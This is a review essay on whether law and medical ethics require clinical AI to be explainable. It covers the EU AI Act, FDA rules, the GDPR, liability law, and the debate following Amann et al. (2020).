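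The European Commission's current text of *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers, such as hospitals, use the system under their own authority. The instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups of people. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so this requirement apparently does not apply to a system without an explanation function.

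Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, which covers human oversight, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and to disregard it in any particular situation, "as appropriate and proportionate". Freyer and colleagues quote a stricter wording than the one now in force. It requires overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, whereas the current text has "properly understand the relevant capacities". It also requires them to take interpretation tools into account "in particular", while the current text mentions these tools only as an example.

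A doctor can interpret an output without knowing the reasons for it. For example, a doctor who sees a 30% risk of disability can interpret the figure correctly if they know that about 30 in 100 similar patients became disabled, and that the developers tested the system on very few people over 85. The best argument for the stricter reading, which requires knowing the reasons, is the medical one that general figures do not tell doctors when to overrule the system. Giorgetti and colleagues therefore think that real oversight needs some explainability. But they also cite an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues in which explained AI advice influenced doctors' prescriptions no more than unexplained advice did. If that is typical, a manufacturer could attach explanations to every output without improving oversight.

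Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The European Commission's text of *Article 86* limits this right to systems listed in Annex III, and Giorgetti and colleagues point out that the list does not include medical devices as such. The explanation also covers only the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

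The copy of Annex III on Springlex does list some health uses, including systems that help authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services, systems that evaluate emergency calls, and systems for emergency patient triage. The Copenhagen software for detecting cardiac arrests evaluates emergency calls, so a patient whose cardiac arrest went unrecognised might have a claim under Article 86, unlike a patient whose scan was misread. The cardiac patient would still have to show that the dispatcher's decision was based on the system's output, which is difficult if dispatchers mostly ignored it.

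The AI Act does not clearly require explanations of individual outputs from an ordinary diagnostic or treatment tool. Amann and colleagues correctly predicted the disclosure of data and testing, but such disclosure is a form of transparency rather than explainability.

### A moving deadline

None of the high-risk requirements apply to medical devices yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Models already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and manufacturers may keep selling new units of them. An opaque system launched in July 2028 could therefore remain on sale for years without meeting Articles 13 and 14. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which could matter a great deal if public hospitals count as public authorities.

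The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. A manufacturer that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so in practice they may determine how much explanation a system must give to be "sufficiently transparent". The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026. By then, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

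Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and calls the amendment's changes more cosmetic than real. The second criticism is fair for explainability, since the wording of the three articles is unchanged. But the amendment also lets the Commission limit requirements of the Act where device law already gives equivalent protection. A further proposal, from December 2025, would make the device rules the main rulebook for medical AI. Eglovitch reports that the AI-specific obligations would then probably go into rules under the Medical Device Regulation. Articles 13 and 14 in their present form may never apply directly to most medical devices.

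### Device approval in the United States

Amann and colleagues do not mention the American rule closest to an explainability requirement. The rule, in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, exempts some decision support software from device regulation. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's guidance on the exemption, issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026, advises developers to describe the algorithm's logic, the data and the validation in plain language.

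US device law gives developers a reason to make software explainable but does not forbid opaque software. A tool that doctors can check for themselves may avoid FDA review, while an opaque one has to be shown to be safe and effective in that review. Many opaque tools have passed it. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI devices, most of them for radiology, where neural networks are common.

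### The GDPR's right to an explanation

Amann and colleagues also noted a debate about whether the GDPR requires explainable AI, and thought legislators might amend its ambiguous wording. The debate arose because a right to an explanation appears only in Recital 71, which is not binding, while the binding articles require only "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Giorgetti and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear what this information should consist of, but the EU Court of Justice had answered that question on 27 February 2025, the day before their article appeared.

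In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a bad risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

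That is close to what the 2020 paper calls a second-level explanation, but post-hoc approximations may not satisfy the words "actually applied". The right covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The patient normally has no such claim if a doctor considers the system's advice before deciding.

The exception could be larger than it looks. In an earlier credit-scoring case, the court held in December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A hospital whose doctors almost always follow a risk score might therefore owe its patients an explanation of that score. Both cases were about credit, so it is uncertain whether the court would extend this reasoning to medicine.

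### Liability

On liability, Amann and colleagues rely on Philipp Hacker and colleagues, who argue that contract and tort law will probably require explainability, since doctors may have to use certain tools to avoid malpractice claims. The paper leaves out a step this argument needs. If a tool is more accurate than doctors, a careful doctor may have to use it, but must also use their own judgement and reject bad advice, which is hard to do without seeing the reasons for it.

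The first half of this argument depends only on accuracy, so it would apply equally to an opaque tool. The second half assumes that courts will expect doctors to examine the reasons for each output. Courts might instead accept that a doctor acted reasonably by relying on a validated device within its intended use, as doctors do with blood tests, or by asking a colleague when the advice looked wrong. Explanations can also increase a doctor's legal risk. If the screen showed that an obviously wrong input drove the prediction and the doctor overlooked it, the patient's lawyer could use that as evidence against the doctor.

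Giorgetti and colleagues think explanations could protect doctors. Courts in many countries judge malpractice partly by evidence-based medicine, so a doctor who can see which studies a system used has some assurance that its advice meets that standard. This would work for a system that retrieves medical literature, but a stroke model trained on patient records has no such studies for a doctor to check, and a list of influential inputs can't replace them.

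Amann and colleagues left the final answer to the courts and expected it fairly soon, but the clearest change since then has come from legislators. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient harmed by a defective system can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. If technical complexity makes the defect or its link to the injury excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the patient shows that it is likely. The directive's recitals cite the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of such difficulty.

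Under these rules a manufacturer may still sell an opaque system, but the opacity will be less useful as a defence. An explanation function could help the manufacturer rebut the presumption, provided the explanations were accurate enough to withstand challenge in court. National negligence law still governs claims against the doctor. The Commission had also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

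## The claim that omitting explainability threatens medical ethics

Using an opaque system can be unethical even where the law allows it. Amann and colleagues conclude that omitting explainability from clinical decision support "poses a threat to core ethical values in medicine" and may harm individual patients and public health.

Amann et al. (2020) make both a strong version of this claim, that explainability is "a necessary requirement", and a conditional one, that developers owe explanations only where they can provide them. In their legal analysis, they write that performance alone is enough when nobody can provide explainability. When discussing non-maleficence, they describe a "prima facie ethical obligation" to reduce opacity, a duty that holds unless a weightier one overrides it.

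The conditional version allows an accurate system that nobody can explain, which the strong version rules out. The number of systems this exception covers depends on what counts as an explanation. If a rough approximation like LIME's is enough, the exception will almost never apply. If an explanation has to let a person reconstruct the prediction, as the paper's definition requires, the exception covers most neural networks. Amann and colleagues do not say which kind of explanation they mean.

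### Autonomy and the patient's values

The argument from autonomy assumes that patients are fully autonomous only if they have meaningful options. A system built to maximise survival may recommend a treatment that a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering would refuse. If the system is opaque, patient and doctor cannot tell whether its goals and weightings match the patient's values. Amann and colleagues conclude that explainability is an ethical prerequisite for systems that support critical medical decisions. They want "value-flexible" AI, which offers the patient several options, and regard explainability as a necessary step towards it.

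Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reply that the harm comes from a lack of choice. The worry would be justified if a system proposed a single treatment and the patient had no say, but a fully readable system could do that too. They suggest that systems should list several suitable treatments with their risks and side effects. The doctor would then have to explain what each treatment means for the patient, but not how the algorithm works.

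Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, thinks patients need more than this. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor can tell her about the side effects and the system's accuracy, but not why the system predicts that this operation will work better than the alternatives. Holm argues that shared decision-making requires that information, though he accepts that doctors may sometimes defer to a validated system without having it.

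Holm's patient has a reasonable complaint, but the explanations that Amann and colleagues have in mind would not resolve it. A list of influential inputs might show that her age and the size of the tumour mattered most. It would not show whether the system was designed to prolong her life or to spare her pain, because the developers decided that when they chose which outcome the model should predict. The same is true of a logistic regression that predicts survival, since its coefficients have nothing to do with suffering.

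Separate predictions for each outcome would help her more. If a system predicts an 80% chance of five-year survival and a 40% chance of lasting pain with one treatment, and 70% and 10% with another, she can choose according to her own values, even without knowing how the system arrived at the figures. If she sees only a ranking, the trade-off between survival and pain has already been made for her. Durán and Jongsma's proposal has the same weakness. The argument from autonomy therefore supports disclosing a system's goal and offering real options, but only modestly supports explaining individual predictions.

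Amann and colleagues also say that patients cannot trust an opaque system enough to follow its guidance with confidence. This claim is partly empirical, and there is some evidence against it. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, cite a study of two citizens' juries as showing that the public trusts accurate systems more than understandable ones.

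### Beneficence and defensive medicine

Beneficence requires doctors to seek the best outcome for each patient. Amann and colleagues argue that doctors can do this only if they can use a system's full capabilities, which includes judging its output and adapting it to the patient. With an opaque system, doctors can only trust the output or not. Amann and colleagues find it hard to imagine how "any 'black box' application" could satisfy the principle, which is again the strong version of the claim.

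Amann and colleagues support this claim with a prediction from Grote and Berens that doctors who cannot question a system may follow it dogmatically, because nobody will blame them for doing what the machine recommended. This is a form of defensive medicine, in which doctors choose what protects them over what is best for the patient. In their conclusion, Amann and colleagues warn that physicians could become "slaves to the tool's output".

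Blackman and Veerapen reply by comparing opaque AI systems to clinical practice guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors weigh them against everything else they know about a patient and depart from them when necessary. Blackman and Veerapen think doctors can treat an opaque system the same way, as one source of advice among several. They prefer this comparison to the more common one with MRI scanners because radiologists understand the physics of a scanner.

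They go too far when they call guidelines "black boxes in their own right". A guideline might say that patients over 65 with a certain heart rhythm should take a blood thinner. The evidence for that rule may be weak, but a doctor can see exactly why it recommends the drug for a particular patient, and can notice that it ignores the patient's recent bleeding. With a well-tested neural network, the doctor has good evidence that it works but can't see how it reaches its advice. Doctors may therefore find it easier to depart from a guideline than from a neural network.

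However, opacity does not force anyone to follow a system's recommendations. Whether doctors practise defensively probably depends more on what courts and hospital managers punish, and an explained recommendation could put them under just as much pressure. The Copenhagen dispatchers mostly ignored their opaque system, which is the opposite of what Grote and Berens feared, but one emergency line is too little evidence to predict what doctors will do elsewhere.

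A better argument from beneficence is that doctors can learn from explanations. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while the system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this and finds that the patient's ethnic group has a higher genetic risk of a disease she had overlooked. If she had deferred to an opaque system, she would have chosen the same treatment but learned nothing for her next patient. Lim and colleagues also describe a model of cardiac arrest outcomes in which creatinine, a marker of kidney function, turned out to matter for patients on a form of heart-lung support. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for deciding who should receive that treatment.

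Lim and colleagues conclude only that the opportunity to learn is a reason to prefer a transparent system, which hospitals must weigh against any loss of accuracy. They add that the argument may be weaker for explanations that match the model poorly. These points fit the conditional version of the claim.

### Non-maleficence and treatments that work for unknown reasons

The paper's most careful argument rests on the duty not to harm patients. Even a validated system will misclassify some patients, and current methods can reveal at least the main features behind a prediction. By omitting these methods, a developer knowingly weakens the doctor's ability to catch those errors, so developers are obliged to reduce opacity. Because the argument depends on what current methods can do, it supports only the conditional version of the claim. Amann and colleagues nevertheless call explainability "a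 necessary characteristic" of AI in clinical use.

The best-known opponent of this view is the philosopher Alex John London. *"Just" accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) summarises his 2019 argument before criticising it. Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing how they worked. According to London, what matters is that somebody has tested whether a treatment or system does what it should. Plausible explanations have also done damage. Blackman and Veerapen quote his example of radical mastectomy, which surgeons long preferred on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false.

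London adds that a general preference for simpler models could cause avoidable illness and death by making tests less accurate. Blackman and Veerapen try to give this concern a mathematical basis. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best explainable one can be no more accurate than the best overall. That is true but proves little, since the difference in accuracy could be zero, as it apparently was for the stroke models that Madai and Frey helped to test.

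Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend interpretability against London's criticism in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022). Blackman and Veerapen quote them as pointing out that accurate predictions do not automatically make patients healthier, because people respond differently to an algorithm than to a colleague or their own judgement.

Amann and colleagues reject the argument that validated performance is enough. They acknowledge that doctors still rely on "anecdotal or purely experiential evidence", but say this is no excuse for going without an explanation when one is available. This misses London's point, since he wants careful testing, not anecdotes. Chan, whom Blackman and Veerapen also quote, has a better reply. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how the drug works, but she knows why she is giving it to this patient. With an opaque system she lacks that second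 kind of knowledge, which would help her recognize when the patient is an exception.

Durán and Jongsma offer the most developed case for relying on tested systems. They argue that doctors are justified in believing an output if a reliable process produced it, a view they call computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks that a result is not an artefact of the model, the system's record in earlier use, and expert judgement. They also argue that post-hoc explanations only move the problem to the explanation method, which is another opaque algorithm that someone would have to vouch for.

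They concede that a doctor cannot decide what to do from a reliable prediction alone. If a system predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. They introduce reliabilism as a view that does not require transparency, meaning some insight into a system's inner workings. But they later damage their position by conceding that such transparency is necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. If they mean this, they disagree with Amann and colleagues much less than it seems.

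A model that is reliable in one hospital may also be less reliable in another. Grote, in a later paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote, says that a drug's effects in a trial often hold elsewhere, whereas a model can perform much worse even in another hospital in the same city. A system for detecting diabetic eye disease did better than expert ophthalmologists during training, but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Durán and Jongsma accept the general point, and say that IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

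This is a serious problem for the comparison with lithium, but explanations would not solve it. People in Thailand could discover that the photographs were too dark without a heat map. Hospitals need to test a system on their own patients and equipment before relying on it, and to keep checking it afterwards.

Explanations can help when a model's predictions are accurate but unsuited to the decision they are used for. In a well-known case, a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. These patients did better only because doctors gave them intensive care. London replies that the model was right about the risk of death under normal treatment, and that using it to decide who needs treatment would be the mistake. He is correct, but someone has to notice the mistake first, and an explanation showing that asthma lowers the predicted risk is a clear warning.

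### Justice and the care-allocation algorithm

Amann and colleagues argue that patients should have equal access to medical progress without unjustified discrimination, that some AI systems discriminate, and that explanations can help developers and doctors detect and correct this. They conclude that explainability is an ethical prerequisite from the standpoint of justice as well. But they argue only that explanations can help, and the conclusion would follow only if developers and doctors could not detect and correct discrimination without them.

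Their example is an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of extra-care patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

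The algorithm was biased because its developers trained it to predict future healthcare costs, although they wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because they have worse access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with the patients' actual health, separately by race, without needing an explanation of any individual score.

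A ranking of inputs probably would not have revealed this bias. It would have listed inputs such as earlier costs, diagnoses and medications, which are all sensible in a model of medical need. An alert reader who saw earlier costs near the top might have asked whether spending was a good measure of illness, but a plain statement that the algorithm predicted costs would have prompted the same question sooner. A readable logistic regression trained to predict the same costs would have had the same bias. The asthma error was easier to see because it appeared as a strange effect of one input.

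Lim and colleagues say that developers can test the fairness of an opaque system by comparing its recommendations with existing data. But the test has to use the right data. Comparing predicted with actual costs would have made this algorithm look fair.

Explanations could even have made matters worse. Freyer and colleagues report Da Silva's worry that post-hoc explanations may supply justifications for biased decisions and so create a false sense of security. Suppose a doctor had asked why a seriously ill Black patient had a low score, and the system had displayed "few hospital visits, low spending last year". That sounds like a good reason to give someone else the place, but it could also describe a patient who has had trouble getting care.

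Rueda and colleagues make a different argument from justice, one that does not depend on finding bias. They accept that accuracy matters most if the aim is to get the most benefit from scarce resources, but they think the procedure must also be fair. In their view, an opaque algorithm for allocating livers for transplant is unfair because nobody can hold it to account. Da Silva, as quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, answers that justice in healthcare requires good reasons for decisions and a chance to challenge them, and that institutions can often provide both without explaining the tool.

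That answer is convincing when a doctor makes the decision and can defend it on other grounds. It is less convincing when a score alone sets the order of a waiting list, because there are then no other grounds for the decision. Many transplant services already rank liver patients by MELD, a published formula based mainly on blood tests, and a patient can check the calculation. If an opaque score replaced MELD, patients could no longer do this. The strong version of the claim is persuasive here, but a system that sets the order by itself goes beyond the decision support that the 2020 paper discusses.

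### How other authors received the paper

Ethicists have not generally accepted that all medical AI must be explainable. Freyer and colleagues found 44 papers, published between 2016 and 2024, that took a reasoned position on the question. Seventeen supported a general requirement and 27 opposed one. Ten of those 27 held that the need for explainability depends on the context, such as the risk involved or the lack of an alternative.

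Freyer and colleagues include Amann et al. (2020) among the 17 and cite it for the claims that explanations help find biases, support consent and shared decision-making, and allow for patients' values. It is also their only source for the claim that explanations reduce false hope and inappropriate interventions.

The totals are less reliable than they seem, because papers that allow exceptions are counted on both sides. Rueda and colleagues are among the 27 because they would accept opaque systems in some circumstances, even though they state in their subtitle that procedural fairness "demands explainability". Amann and colleagues also allow an exception, for cases where explanation is impossible, but are counted on the other side.

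Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. Their review appeared in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*, the journal that had published the 2020 paper. They quote that paper six times, on consent, patients' options, disagreements between doctor and system, the doctor's role in conveying explanations, the need to use a system's full capabilities, and defensive medicine. Most of these passages stand opposite a rebuttal from another author. (The one on defensive medicine is really Amann and colleagues' summary of Grote and Berens.)

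Blackman and Veerapen conclude that there is a compelling case against opaque systems that decide by themselves, but that explainability is not necessary where a human makes the decision. They complain that many defenders of explainability confuse opaque AI with automated decisions. This criticism is fair to the 2020 paper's argument from autonomy, which partly assumes that the system's preferred treatment will prevail, but less fair to its argument from beneficence, which is about doctors who have the final say and defer to the system anyway. Giving doctors the final say protects against this only if they are willing and able to disagree with the system.

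Later authors mostly cite the paper for its broad claim. Rueda and colleagues cite it for the view that unexplainable decision support threatens all four principles and may harm individuals and public health. Lim and colleagues cite it, with two other works, for the concern that patient autonomy or informed consent requires transparency. They note that other authors dispute this, but they set the question aside. When citing the paper, neither group mentions its exception for systems that nobody can explain, which takes up half a sentence.
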